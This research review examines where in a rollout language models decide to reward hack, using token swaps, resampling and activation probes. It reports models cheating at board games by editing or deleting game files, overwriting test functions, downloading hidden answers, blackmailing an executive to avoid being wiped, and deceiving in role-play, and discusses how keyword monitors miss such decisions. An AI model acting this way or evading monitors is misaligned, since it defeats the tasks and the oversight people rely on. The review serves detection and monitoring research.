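The update-direction study also tested whether training depends on unlikely tokens. While training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it blocked the model from sampling the least likely tokens at each position, which together held 5% of the probability. The trained model did substantially worse, and stricter filters lowered performance further. A hack that starts with an unlikely token should also depend on the model sampling that token, because training can't reinforce a token that the model never writes.

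### Why hacking might be different

A mathematical solution can fail at any of dozens of steps, so training has many choices to improve. Overwriting `run_tests()` takes one short block of code, so training could concentrate its changes on far fewer tokens than it does when improving mathematics. Those changes might also be larger. Training the mathematics models mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked near the top, whereas the opening of a hack that appears in one rollout in a thousand may start far down the ranking.

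The tokens that change may also not look like decisions. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 swaps in 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had never solved. Ordinary changes of wording made up 74.7% of the swaps, while opening words, pauses such as "Wait" and the prefix "Re" made up only 2.6%. Many of the wording changes may have had no effect, since the classification did not measure their outcome shifts. But inserting "Wait" by rule at positions where the trained model tended to write it cut the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. *Sparse but Critical* also reports that the base-model tokens that ruined the trained model's answers were mostly plausible, and often interchangeable to a human reader. A monitor that searches for words like "cheat" or "bypass" could therefore miss the tokens where training changed what the model went on to do.

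A uniform change inside the model can also produce sparse changes in its output, so sparse output changes don't show that the internal change was sparse. Suppose that training lowers the log-odds of the model's preferred token by 1 at every position. If that token had a probability of 50%, it falls to 27%, but if it had 99.9%, it falls only to 99.7%. The result would look like a few large changes where the model was uncertain, and a researcher could mistake it for a trigger that activates only in certain contexts.

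A small experiment, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, examined the weights and activations of Qwen2.5-0.5B after GRPO training on arithmetic with an honest reward. The weights had changed by only about 0.03%, nearly uniformly across layers. On identical text, the activations had shifted by up to 25% in the last layer, about a hundred times as much as under random weight changes of the same size. In the early and middle layers, a single direction explained 40% to 50% of the shift. The change was therefore spread throughout the weights but fairly concentrated in the activations, and neither fact could have been inferred from the tokens. Akgül and colleagues found that an adapter with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model could reproduce the trained model's accuracy, which also suggests a simple change. But the adapter runs at every token, so its small size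 is weak evidence of how many tokens it affects.

Results from models that do hack give some support to the commenter's guess of exactly one direction. *Breaking Bad* (2026) added a "task badness" direction, which represents a task going badly, to a model's activations. This raised the rate of hacking on one task from 41% to 87%. Subtracting the direction also reduced cheating more than subtracting any other direction the researchers built independently. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, extracted three directions from coding models that had learned to exploit their tests. One tracked whether the model judged a solution correct, another whether it expected the solution to pass the tests, and the third whether it could explain how to exploit the gap. Removing all three together reduced hacking. Both teams chose in advance what to look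 for, so their results show that a direction can strongly influence hacking, but not how many such directions there are.

### The experiment on a hacking model

The direct test would swap tokens between an honest checkpoint and a hacking one. Both should be trained from the same starting model on the same problems, with a loophole in the reward for only one. If the hacking model were swapped with its starting model instead, the differences would also include everything else it learned about coding. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* already trains such pairs. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) takes a further precaution by starting from older models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, because newer ones may have habits from their developers' own reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* releases trained hacking models and some intermediate checkpoints,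 which could save part of the work.

The experimenter would have the honest model write solutions, for example in the LeetCode environment of Wong and colleagues, and swap in the hacking model's tokens where the two models diverged. They would allow one swap per response, then two, four and so on, and measure how often the result was a hack. A control would make the same number of swaps at random positions.

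If replacing one or two of the honest model's tokens with the hacking model's closed most of the gap between their hack rates, training would have taught the hack at a few tokens. In the median example, a single swap at the `run_tests` fork would raise the hack rate from 20% to 76%, which is the entire effect of training. If the rate instead rose gradually over dozens of swaps within the same response, the changes would still be sparse, but a monitor would have to combine evidence from many positions. A hack rate that stayed low until nearly every token came from the hacking model would support the hypothesis of many small changes. If swaps in the first line were enough, the hack would be determined early in the response, and a monitor could focus on that line.

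If swapping in `def run_tests` made the honest model hack, that would be weak evidence that the decision happened there, because almost any model will finish the function once those words are in its code. The swap would show that training had changed the odds at that position, but the hacking model might already have been likely to write those words from the start of the method. The experimenter could check by swapping only earlier tokens and seeing whether the honest model then wrote `def run_tests` by itself.

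The reverse swap, which puts an honest token into a hacking model's output, matters more for prevention. A model stopped from redefining the test function at the end of the method may do it two lines later, or special-case the tests instead. Steering could focus on one position if an honest token there prevented most hacks, but would have to intervene everywhere the hack could restart if the model kept returning to it.

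No one appears to have published this swap for a hacking model. The closest test comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, on coding solutions that exploited flawed tests and included no reasoning. They then had this copy write reasoning and gave the first words of it to a second copy, which had only just started its training on exploits. The second copy continued the reasoning from there.

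Without any of the donor's words, the second copy exploited the tests in about 0.03% of attempts. The rate rose to 4.1% with the donor's first five words, 13.1% with 45 words and 18.6% with 100 words. The donor succeeded in about 34% of cases, so five words raised the rate more than a hundredfold but recovered only about an eighth of the donor's hacking, while 100 words recovered just over half. The effect seems to build up over the passage rather than come from a single trigger in the opening words, although transplanting whole passages can't show which words were responsible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote openings meant to lead to each exploit, but these never raised the rate above 0.9%, so an explicit push towards the hack was not enough to match the effect of the donor's text.

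Of 56 exploits the model produced on its own at an early checkpoint, 62.5% contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. At a later checkpoint, only 16.7% of 192 exploits lacked such a word, and the first one typically appeared 41% of the way through the reasoning. The researchers describe the early exploits as looking accidental and the later ones as deliberate, which suggests that where a hack begins can shift during training. However, they used supervised fine-tuning, which *Sparse but Critical* found changes far more positions than reinforcement learning does, so a model that learned to hack from reward might need fewer borrowed words.

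## What resampling reasoning and actions shows

Swapping tokens between two models requires their next-token probabilities, which companies usually withhold for their strongest systems. Resampling requires only rerunning a rollout from a chosen point. In *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) resampled OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 as they played board games in which they could cheat. Their work is the closest direct test of where in a rollout a model turns to reward hacking. Both models had already finished training, so the results can show where a trained model chooses to hack, but not which tokens during training led it to learn to hack.

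### A game that honest play cannot win

The main game is tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, where four in a row wins. The opponent moves first and plays perfectly, which guarantees it the win. The model scores 10 points for a win and loses 1 point for a draw or a loss. It plays by typing commands on the computer that runs the game, so it can cheat, for example by editing the file that stores the board. It can also request a hint, which reveals the best next move and deducts a number of points that the researchers vary.

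Before the official game, the model reads the game's code, which exposes the loopholes, and plays a practice game, which it loses. The researchers end the rollout as soon as the model buys a hint. If it tries to cheat first, they count the rollout as a hack. The results go into the hint-hack ratio:

hint-hack ratio = hint rollouts / (hint rollouts + hack rollouts)

The point penalty for taking the hint strongly affects this ratio, which falls roughly in a straight line as the penalty rises. At 11 points, when a win with a hint would score no better than a loss, o3, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost never took one. A number in the prompt can therefore change how likely the model is to hack before it has written anything. Offering the hint at a penalty keeps the outcome uncertain enough to study. When Kroiz and colleagues removed the hint, hack rates in tic-tac-toe were all close to 0%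 or 100%, so the starting value of the hack probability curve, h₀, was already near 0 or 1 and changed little during the rest of the rollout.

Events during the rollout also affect how often models hack. o3 and GPT-5 hacked more often after losing the practice game than after beating a deliberately weak opponent. Merely telling o3 in the prompt that it had lost made little difference.

### Where o3 turns towards hacking

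OpenAI's interface does not let outsiders restart a response halfway through, so Kroiz and colleagues resampled whole actions. An action is one command and its result, together with any reasoning that led to it. For each action, they ran 20 rollouts from just before it and 20 from just after it, and took the difference between the two hint-hack ratios. They did this for four o3 rollouts, two of each kind:

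| How the rollout ended | Actions with the largest shifts | What o3 did there |
|---|---|---|
| Hack | 3 | Tried to read the game engine's code and failed |
| Hint | 5, 6 and 7 | Went straight to the practice game |
| Hack | 7 | Tried to read the game engine's code and failed |
| Hint | 7 | Went straight to the practice game |

The same fork appears in all four. The game engine includes the opponent's program, which the researchers had compiled so that o3 could not read it. o3's attempt to read it returned only an error message and gave o3 no information about how to cheat, but it still made o3 more likely to hack and less likely to use hints. The reasoning before the attempt may explain this. In one rollout, OpenAI's summary of that reasoning included a wish to avoid hints in order to maximise the score, which could have led o3 both to look at the code and, later, to cheat.

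o3's actions were nearly identical in every rollout up to the fork, so earlier actions cannot explain why some rollouts ended in hacks and others in hints. The prompt had not determined the outcome either, since in the first of the two hint rollouts the ratio was still about 0.5 just before the fork and reached about 0.8 after it.

A rise of that size only just exceeds the sampling error for 20 rollouts on each side, which is about 0.28. The agreement between the four rollouts is better evidence than any single jump. It also matches the researchers' earlier, broader comparison, in which attempts to read the code were much more common in rollouts that ended in hacks. They call their evidence moderate, which seems right. An early fork would also fit *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, a 2026 study in which a probe's hack signal was concentrated near the start of agents' trajectories.

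The hint-hack ratio makes the result harder to interpret because it leaves out every rollout in which the model neither hacks nor buys a hint. Suppose that 100 rollouts resampled before an action contain 10 hacks, 40 hints and 50 honest losses, and 100 resampled after it contain 10 hacks, 10 hints and 80 honest losses. The hack rate stays at 10%, but the ratio falls from 0.8 (40/50) to 0.5 (10/20), which looks like a strong push towards hacking. For o3, the failed attempt to read the code might have made hacks more common, hints less common, or both. A hack probability curve has to plot the hack rate instead of this ratio.

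An action is also a much larger unit than a token. It can contain hundreds of tokens of reasoning, a command and the computer's reply, any of which could have caused the shift in outcomes. Developers could still use the finding to decide where to look more closely, but they could hardly treat the action as a violation, since the prompt tells the model to study the game's code.

Turning points can also span more than one action. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembered the earlier games and could use a loophole to find the hidden word. They often played several games before their first hack, and then almost always hacked again. The first hack may have made later ones more likely, or the models may have kept hacking simply because they now knew about the loophole. To separate these explanations, one could rerun the later games with the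 loophole still in the model's memory but the first hack removed.

### Why a rare sample can look like a decision

In GPT-5, unlike in o3, attempts to read the engine's code had no visible relation to whether the model later hacked. Kroiz and colleagues resampled one rollout that ended in a hint and two that ended in hacks.

They describe GPT-5's hint rollout as drifting gradually towards a ratio of 1. The largest shifts came at mundane actions: reading the game's code, starting the practice game and making a practice move. Starting the practice game alone raised the ratio from about 0.5 to about 0.9, more than the whole rise in o3's hint rollout, so the drift was less gradual than they suggest. GPT-5's rollout contains no explanation of why that action mattered.

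Both hack rollouts had abrupt jumps. In one, GPT-5 avoided the charge for a hint by loading the hint program itself. When the researchers resampled that action 20 times, GPT-5 never loaded the program. In the other, GPT-5 first played on without a hint at a point where it would usually have bought one. Two actions later, in a losing position, it deleted the game's files to start over.

The ratio is especially misleading in this last rollout. Once GPT-5 had passed up the hint, none of the 20 resampled rollouts ended in either a hack or a hint, so the ratio was zero divided by zero. One action later, one rollout ended in a hack and one in a hint, which gives a ratio of 0.5. The hack rate rose only from 0% to 5% at that action, then jumped to 100% when GPT-5 deleted the files, which was the hack itself.

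In jumps like these, the action did change the outcome. Fresh rollouts from the same two points would confirm the change, so this usual remedy for sampling error does not help. The problem is that the rollout was chosen because it ended in a hack, and any such rollout must contain the moment when the hack happened, however unlikely that moment was.

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions and has a 1% chance of hacking at each one. About 18% of its rollouts will contain a hack, and in each of those the curve will jump by more than 0.8 at a single action. The jump is about as likely at any action, so each action contributes only about 5% of the total expected squared shift, compared with 88% for the `run_tests` fork in the median task. A researcher who examined only one of these rollouts might report that the agent decides at action 7, but in another rollout the jump might come at action 15.

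A monitor could still recognise such a hack as it happened. It could not save effort by watching only action 7.

More resampling at the suspicious action helps a little. If an action does not recur in 20 attempts, its probability is below about 14% with 95% confidence, so it could still be either uncommon or extremely rare. A better approach is to look for the same fork in many rollouts and average the results, so that a single odd trace has little influence. Macar and colleagues did this in a separate experiment where the open model Qwen3-8B decided whether to invite job applicants to an interview. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 reasoning traces, resampled only once from each sentence, and pooled sentences with similar meanings. Sentences that described the applicant as overqualified, for example, reliably pushed the model towards "no".

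The same experiment shows that a model may make a decision before it writes the sentence stating it. After writing "Therefore, the answer is no", the model answered "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. The same could be true of `def run_tests`.

GPT-5's stated ethical concerns were also of little use for predicting what it would do. Kroiz and colleagues ran 200 rollouts from one fixed point, just after GPT-5 had lost the practice game, and 43 ended in hacks. In some of these, the summary of its reasoning called an exploit ethically questionable before GPT-5 used it. Among rollouts in which GPT-5 considered an exploit, voicing such concerns made no significant difference to the hint-hack ratio, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

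### Which sentences lead to blackmail

With open models, researchers can read the full reasoning and restart it at any sentence. Macar and colleagues did this in *Thought Branches* for models that resort to blackmail and models that follow a hint without mentioning it. Both experiments show how a model can arrive at a misaligned or hidden choice in its reasoning, but neither studies reward hacking or follows a model through training.

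In the blackmail scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns from the messages that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, is about to wipe Alex and is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and ran 100 rollouts for each sentence.

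The researchers first used the counterfactual importance measure from *Thought Anchors*, which compares a sentence with replacements that have a different meaning. By this measure, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important. But models often return to an idea, so replacing one sentence may only delay it. For example, a model that does not propose threatening Kyle in one sentence may do so three sentences later. The researchers therefore added a stricter measure that uses only the rollouts in which the idea never comes back.

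By the stricter measure, sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair, had a notably large effect. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost none. They changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003, which by Pinsker's inequality means they moved the chance of blackmail by less than four percentage points on average. They were also the easiest to remove, since the idea stopped returning after one to four rounds of resampling. A monitor that looked for declarations of self-interest would therefore flag sentences that hardly affect what the model does.

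The result for plans is harder to interpret, because the stricter measure selects rollouts by what the model writes later. A model that blackmails Kyle will nearly always write down a plan first, so rollouts that never contain a plan will include little blackmail, wherever the original sentence appeared. Likewise, in the median task, rollouts that never contain `def run_tests` cannot include that hack, so any early remark about redefining the function would score highly. A plan is probably a necessary step towards blackmail, but the model may already have been likely to blackmail before it wrote one. This selection makes the result for self-preservation more convincing, because those sentences had little effect even when the idea disappeared completely.

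Macar and colleagues also tried to prevent blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect, and neither did sentences from other models or from the same model's other traces. Sentences that the model itself produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Similarly, in EleutherAI's experiment, the donor model's own words raised the rate of exploits, but openings written by Claude hardly did. A test of a suspected fork therefore needs replacement text that the model could plausibly have written there, or a real fork may appear to have no effect.

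### How an unmentioned hint takes hold

The second experiment is closer to a known kind of reward hack, in which a model copies an answer from its prompt without saying so. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the model gave that answer at least ten percentage points more often with the hint. For each question, they picked one reasoning trace that ended with the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

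They then measured the effect of the reasoning separately from the effect of the hint:

1. They cut the trace off after a given sentence.
2. They placed this partial reasoning after the same question, but without the hint.
3. They let the model finish 100 times and recorded how often it gave the hinted answer.
4. They repeated this for every sentence in the trace.

The hinted answer became more likely as the model received more of the borrowed reasoning. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint's influence is subtle and spread across the reasoning, usually building gradually instead of spiking at one sentence. The hint may work partly by making the model reconsider less, since the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

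Some of this rise was inevitable, because the researchers chose traces that ended with the hinted answer, so the curve had to climb towards 100% by the end. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful control, since their curve would climb too. The shape of the climb in each trace is more informative than the fact that it rises, but averaging over 40 questions hides that shape, just as averaging accuracy did in the token-swapping experiments.

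The curves for individual traces avoid this problem. They usually rise gradually, which is evidence against a single decisive sentence, though there may be exceptions. With 100 rollouts at each point, the method can rule out large jumps but can't distinguish a smooth rise from a series of small jumps. If a hack developed in the same way, the model would not conceal its choice in any one sentence, and a monitor would have to add up slight biases across the whole trace.

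### How often one sentence is enough

A much larger study of deception suggests that both patterns are common. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) gave four open reasoning models roles in which deception was advantageous, such as a used-car seller who knows about the car's defects. Without ever telling the models to deceive, they collected 50,000 deceptive and 50,000 honest traces. They then used binary search to narrow down where the sharpest change occurred in each trace, running 50 continuations at every sentence they tested.

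In 16.0% of GPT-OSS-20B's deceptive traces, at least one sentence raised the chance of deception by more than 0.3. The figure was 58.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the other two models fell in between. On average, the first such sentence came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning, whereas o3's fork came earlier, before it started the practice game.

The difference between the models may reflect where their curves start more than how concentrated their decisions are. If a model has an 80% chance of deceiving before it begins to reason, that chance can rise by only 20 percentage points in a deceptive trace but must fall by 80 in an honest one. GPT-OSS-20B fits this description, since 71.0% of its honest traces contained a drop of more than 30 points, compared with only 21.2% for the Qwen model. When the honest and deceptive figures are averaged for each model, the share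 of traces with such a shift falls in a much narrower range, from 31% to 44%. In most traces, then, Merrill and Srivastava found no single sentence that moved the chance by more than 30 points towards the eventual outcome.

Sampling error can't explain the jumps they found. A change of 0.3 is about three standard errors, and they tested about 14 sentences per trace, so chance would produce a false jump in at most about 2% of traces. The search may have missed some real jumps, particularly where a later sentence reversed the change. About two thirds of the changes above 0.1 were between 0.1 and 0.2, and with 50 continuations per sentence, many of these smaller changes could be noise.

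### From sentences to tokens

A decisive sentence may contain many tokens that could have gone differently. The best token-level evidence comes from *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), which studied ordinary multiple-choice questions. At every token of Llama-3-8B's answers, the researchers generated 200 continuations for each likely next token, or 1,000 for two of the questions. With that many samples, the estimated probabilities of the final answers stayed flat or drifted slowly from token to token, apart from a few sharp changes that sometimes took only one token. With 20 samples, the number that Kroiz and colleagues used for each action, these changes were hard to tell from noise.

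Only 35 of the 100 questions had a fork where the distribution of answers shifted by more than 0.15 in one step, and only 21 had a shift of more than 0.20. Llama also wrote these answers by always choosing its most likely token. A model that hacks in one rollout in five may never hack when it generates text this way, so a study of hacking would have to start from randomly sampled rollouts, where rare samples can again be mistaken for decisions.

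In one hand-picked example, a Qwen3 reasoning model had about a 30% chance of answering an anatomy question correctly. It then wrote "anterior", a word it had only a 14% chance of choosing, and its chance of a correct answer rose to about 80%. If the alternatives all led to similar success rates, the choice of word at this position accounts for only about a fifth of the remaining uncertainty about whether the model would answer correctly, even though it looks as if the model decided the answer there. In the other 86% of cases, the model would have written something else, and its chance of success would have fallen only slightly, to about 22%, leaving the answer to depend on later tokens.

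Resampling supports a claim about where reward hacking is decided only at the level of actions. In one game, an early choice by o3 changes how likely it is to hack rather than buy a hint. The sentence-level evidence comes from other behaviour, where some choices depend on one sentence and others build up over many. Single words can sharply change the answer to an ordinary question, but there is no comparable token-by-token measurement for a hack.

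The board games are poorly suited to resampling at every token. Kroiz and colleagues tried two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and both often bought hints even at 11 points, so their choices did not follow the scoring. The LeetCode environment of Wong and colleagues is more promising because its model is open, hacks readily and answers without written reasoning. For a 300-token solution, 100 rollouts at every token would take only 30,000 short rollouts. The experimenter would need a checkpoint that hacks on some attempts at a problem and not on others, and would have to test many rollouts to learn whether the same fork recurs.

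## When signs of a hack appear in internal activations and agent behaviour

Resampling can find where the chance of a hack changes, but a monitor can't rerun every response hundreds of times. A probe needs far less compute because it uses activations the model already produces as it writes. If the model decides to hack at a few tokens, the probe's score might spike there and then fall. If it decided earlier, the score might stay high throughout, and if the decision built up gradually, the score might climb. But the timing of the score alone can't show where the model decided, because a signal can predict a hack without causing it.

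### Spikes before a hacking edit

The most detailed evidence of spikes comes from Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They studied Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on programming tasks from ImpossibleBench. The tests in these tasks contradict each other, for example by expecting two different outputs for the same input, so an honest solution can't pass. Of the 103 transcripts, one per task, 42 contained a successful hack. The transcripts average roughly 80,000 tokens and run up to 120 turns.

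A second language model, GLM-5, labelled individual sentences in the transcripts. It labelled a sentence as hacking when the agent was working towards passing the tests by a trick, such as special-casing an input. It used the label declining when the agent accepted that the tests would fail or rejected a workaround as cheating. The hacking labels matched human labels fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.784, where 1 is perfect.

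From these labels, the researchers built a "hack direction" in the model's activations:

1. They averaged the activations at layer 35 over the tokens of each sentence.
2. Within each transcript, they subtracted the average for all other reasoning sentences from the average for hacking sentences. Averaging these differences over the transcripts gave a hacking vector, v_h.
3. They did the same for declining sentences, which gave a declining vector, v_d.
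4. They scaled both vectors to length 1, subtracted the declining vector from the hacking one, and scaled the result to length 1.

A token's score is how far its activations point along this direction. The researchers used an interpretability tool to list the words most associated with each end of the direction. It returned "trick" and "disguised" for the hacking end, and "confirm" and "correct" for the other.

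Meek and colleagues noticed that the score was especially volatile shortly before a hack, so they tested whether its maximum or its mean over the model's most recent reasoning tokens better predicted a hacking edit, meaning a code change that GLM-5 judged to implement a hack. Both predictors also used the turn number, the amount of earlier reasoning and the number of earlier submissions. They compared the predictors by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

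The maximum consistently predicted better than the mean. The size of the difference is less clear because the researchers plotted the AUCs as curves without printing their values.

Brief spikes would produce this pattern. In a window of 100 tokens, a jump of 10 points lasting five tokens raises the mean by only 0.5 but can raise the maximum by 10. A rise of 0.5 across the whole window raises both by 0.5.

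A spike in the score may occur without an outcome shift. The hack direction comes from sentences about hacking, so the score should rise whenever the model writes about a hack, including one it later rejects. Meek and colleagues found that some of their hacking sentences only considered a hack, and they warned GLM-5 in its instructions that these agents often change their minds within a sentence or two. A spike could also come after the decision, since a sentence announcing a hack may only state a choice the model has already made, like "Therefore, the answer is no" in the hiring experiment.

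Resampling from just before and just after each spike could distinguish these cases, but Meek and colleagues did not try it. They reduced hacking by limiting the score's peaks, which suggests that the direction affects behaviour. However, they applied the limit throughout the reasoning, so the result can't show which peaks mattered.

### Deciding to hack or preparing to act

A probe for hacking may partly detect that the model is about to act. Hacking and declining sentences both tend to come late in a stretch of reasoning, shortly before the model edits a file or submits its code. Their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means pointing the same way. A probe that compared hacking sentences only with ordinary reasoning would pick up what the two share and might fire before honest submissions too.

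Subtracting one vector from the other removes the part they share. Since both have length 1, their difference is at right angles to their sum:

(v_h − v_d) · (v_h + v_d) = 1 − 1 = 0

This does not make the score fully independent of how close the next action is. Meek and colleagues built another direction to represent approaching an action, using turns that contained no hacking or declining sentences. They compared tokens 20 to 60 positions before the end of the reasoning with tokens more than 200 positions before it, matched for how long the model had already been reasoning. On new transcripts, this direction separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.56 for a probe that used only the token's position in the turn.

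The approach direction had a cosine similarity of −0.24 with the hack direction, probably because a model that declines to hack usually submits its failing solution straight away, which ties declining sentences more closely to finishing than hacking sentences. The hack score therefore tends to fall as an action approaches, so nearness to the action can't easily explain spikes before a hack. But nearness could exaggerate the gap between hacks and honest submissions, because a low score may partly reflect readiness to submit. When the researchers removed the approach direction from the score, the scores still diverged between reasoning that led to hacks and reasoning that led to honest submissions.

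### Signals that change slowly

In *Breaking Bad*, the "task badness" signal built up over several turns before the model tampered with the tests. The researchers extracted the signal from stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly, with no hacking in any of them. They then tracked it in Qwen3.6-27B on an impossible coding task. In 48 cheating transcripts, it rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' overall size over the ten turns before the first tampering. It barely changed over the matching turns in 48 transcripts without cheating.

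The size of the signal's rise distinguished transcripts with cheating from those without it, with an AUC of 0.77. The signal's absolute level was a poor warning, because in 73% of the transcripts without cheating it at some point reached the level at which cheating occurred in the others.

This slow rise is compatible with the spikes that Meek and colleagues found. The rising signal was averaged over each turn, which would hide a spike lasting a few tokens. It also measured how badly the task was going, whereas the hack direction measures how closely the model's reasoning resembles planning a trick. Each failed attempt could make a model more likely to cheat, and a particular token could still determine whether it cheats on the next turn.

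Averaging over transcripts could also make sudden jumps look gradual, as in the token-swapping experiments. The choice of comparison turns could exaggerate the rise. Transcripts without cheating have no hack to align on, so the researchers aligned them on the turn at which the cheating model typically hacked. If models tend to cheat just after a failed submission, the signal would be high then even if it didn't influence the cheating.

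Steering experiments show that the direction can influence hacking, but the signal's natural rise was only about a tenth as large as the change the researchers made by steering. They conclude that natural variation in the signal probably accounts for only part of the hacking. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was as high in honest failures as in hacks, so it tracked failure without indicating how the model would respond.

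*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* tracked a hack score within single responses and found a different pattern for each model family. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score started high and fell as the reasoning went on. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose towards the end. In Falcon3-7B, it rose late when 5% or 10% of the training examples showed reward hacking, and was more even when the share was higher. The patterns were similar for reasoning limits from 64 to 512 tokens.

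For each model, the researchers fine-tuned two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They then trained the classifier to tell which adapter had produced each activation. Every token from the hacking adapter counted as a positive example, including commas and harmless sentences. Because the classifier was not trained to recognise decisions, its results don't show that Llama decides early and Qwen decides late.

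The classifier may therefore detect the adapter from its general effect on the activations, whatever the response contains. Llama's falling score could mean that this effect is strongest near the start of a response. The researchers also averaged the score over blocks of 64 tokens, so a jump from 0.1 to 0.9 lasting five tokens would raise a block's average by only 0.06. The averaged curves can show slow trends but would largely hide the kind of short spike expected from a local decision.

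Wilhelm and Kao (2026), two of the same researchers, later tested whether such a score could predict what an agent would do next. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* used a text-based game with added exploits, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. They used the model's activations at one step to predict whether it would use an exploit at the next. The AUC for Qwen was 0.769, based on 184 exploits. The fifth of steps with the highest predicted risk immediately preceded 68% of the exploits, but exploits were rare, so only about one in twelve of those steps was followed by one.

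The adapter that exploited the game most was trained on an even mixture of hacking and ordinary examples, and it did not have the highest average hack score. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high score reflects a general tendency that leads to a hack only in some situations. Even the AUC of 0.769 may partly reflect differences between adapters, because the researchers kept whole episodes out of the classifier's training data but not whole adapters.

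They also tested token entropy. Adding it to the hack score raised average precision, which emphasises the highest-ranked steps, from 0.134 to 0.156. But the AUC fell to 0.744, and the riskiest fifth of steps then contained only 61% of the exploits. Entropy predicted bad moves in general better than the hack score did, with an AUC of 0.601 compared with 0.565. The model's uncertainty may therefore be a better sign that it is about to make a mistake than that it is about to hack.

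### Early reconnaissance and later exploits

Studies of whole agent runs disagree on whether the signs of a hack appear near the start or later. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* found them early, using a detector, a small separate model that reads a record of the agent's actions, reasoning and results. To see which actions influenced the detector, the researchers deleted them one at a time and measured how much its hack score changed. In runs that contained hacks, the first fifth of the actions accounted for about 54% of the total change. Agents typically began by inspecting the program that would check their work, then exploited it.

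One reason to doubt that hacks start this early in ordinary use is that the agents had been told to hack, so they had cause to look for a weakness immediately. The researchers removed that instruction from the records before training the detector, but it had already affected what the agents did.

Second, the detector may have read only the beginning of many runs. It accepts at most 4,096 tokens, and the researchers roughly estimate that a run is 10,000 tokens long. If the detector ignores everything past its limit, deleting a later action can't change its score. The first fifth of a 10,000-token run (2,000 tokens) would then account for about 49% of the total even if every action the detector read mattered equally, which is close to the 54% reported.

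The deletions also measure influence on the detector, not on the agent, and an action can help the detector identify a hack without having made the hack more likely. The detector relied heavily on what the agent wrote about its actions. Its AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.621 when it was given only the commands and their results.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) selected 456 runs with complete records from more than 31,000 public agent runs on three benchmarks. Human annotators found reward hacking in 314 of them and marked when each agent began looking for weaknesses, first tried an exploit and first succeeded. These counts do not estimate how often agents hack, because the runs were not a random sample and included some in which researchers had deliberately elicited exploits.

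The agents began looking for ways to cheat early, but they usually did legitimate work before trying one. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. In one task, an agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and submitted them in the required format. Another run on the same task solved it honestly and received the same reward, so the opportunity to cheat did not by itself determine whether an agent cheated.

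An agent may read the grading code in its first few actions, work honestly for an hour, and use what it learned only when its solution fails. A detector could then predict the exploit from the early inspection. An annotator would date the exploit to when the agent carried it out, though the agent may have decided on it at some other time than either of these.

Suppose half of an agent's rollouts inspect the grader. The chance of a hack is 25% at the start, then rises to 40% in rollouts that inspect the grader and falls to 10% in those that don't. The inspection then accounts for 12% of the decision, by the same measure that gave 88% for the `run_tests` fork. It would be a useful warning, but most of the decision would come later. If the 40% and 10% came from comparing different agents, the 12% could be too high, because agents already inclined to hack may be more likely to inspect the grader.

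The median of 60% is also weak evidence that agents wait for a particular moment, since the median would be 50% if exploits began at random points. The order of events in each run is more informative. An agent that tries an exploit right after a failed honest attempt may be responding to the failure. Resampling from before and after the failure could test this.

Of the 314 runs with hacks, 80 contained at least two independent exploits, so an agent may hack again after a monitor catches its first exploit.

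### What a probe can find before the response begins

If a model settles on a hack before it starts writing, a probe might find evidence of this at the last token of the prompt. The small arithmetic experiment that measured how training changed Qwen2.5-0.5B's weights and activations also included such a probe. The model had to add and subtract a series of numbers, but the grader also accepted the total you get by ignoring the minus signs. The prompt included this wrong total as the answer from a previous attempt, and the model learned to copy it.

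A probe at the last token of the prompt barely predicted which rollouts would end in a hack. Its AUC was 0.565, close to the 0.54 of a control with shuffled labels. The AUC rose to 0.996 once the model had written a few tokens, and to 0.998 when the probe averaged over the whole response. The experimenter concluded that the model chose to copy the answer during sampling, not before.

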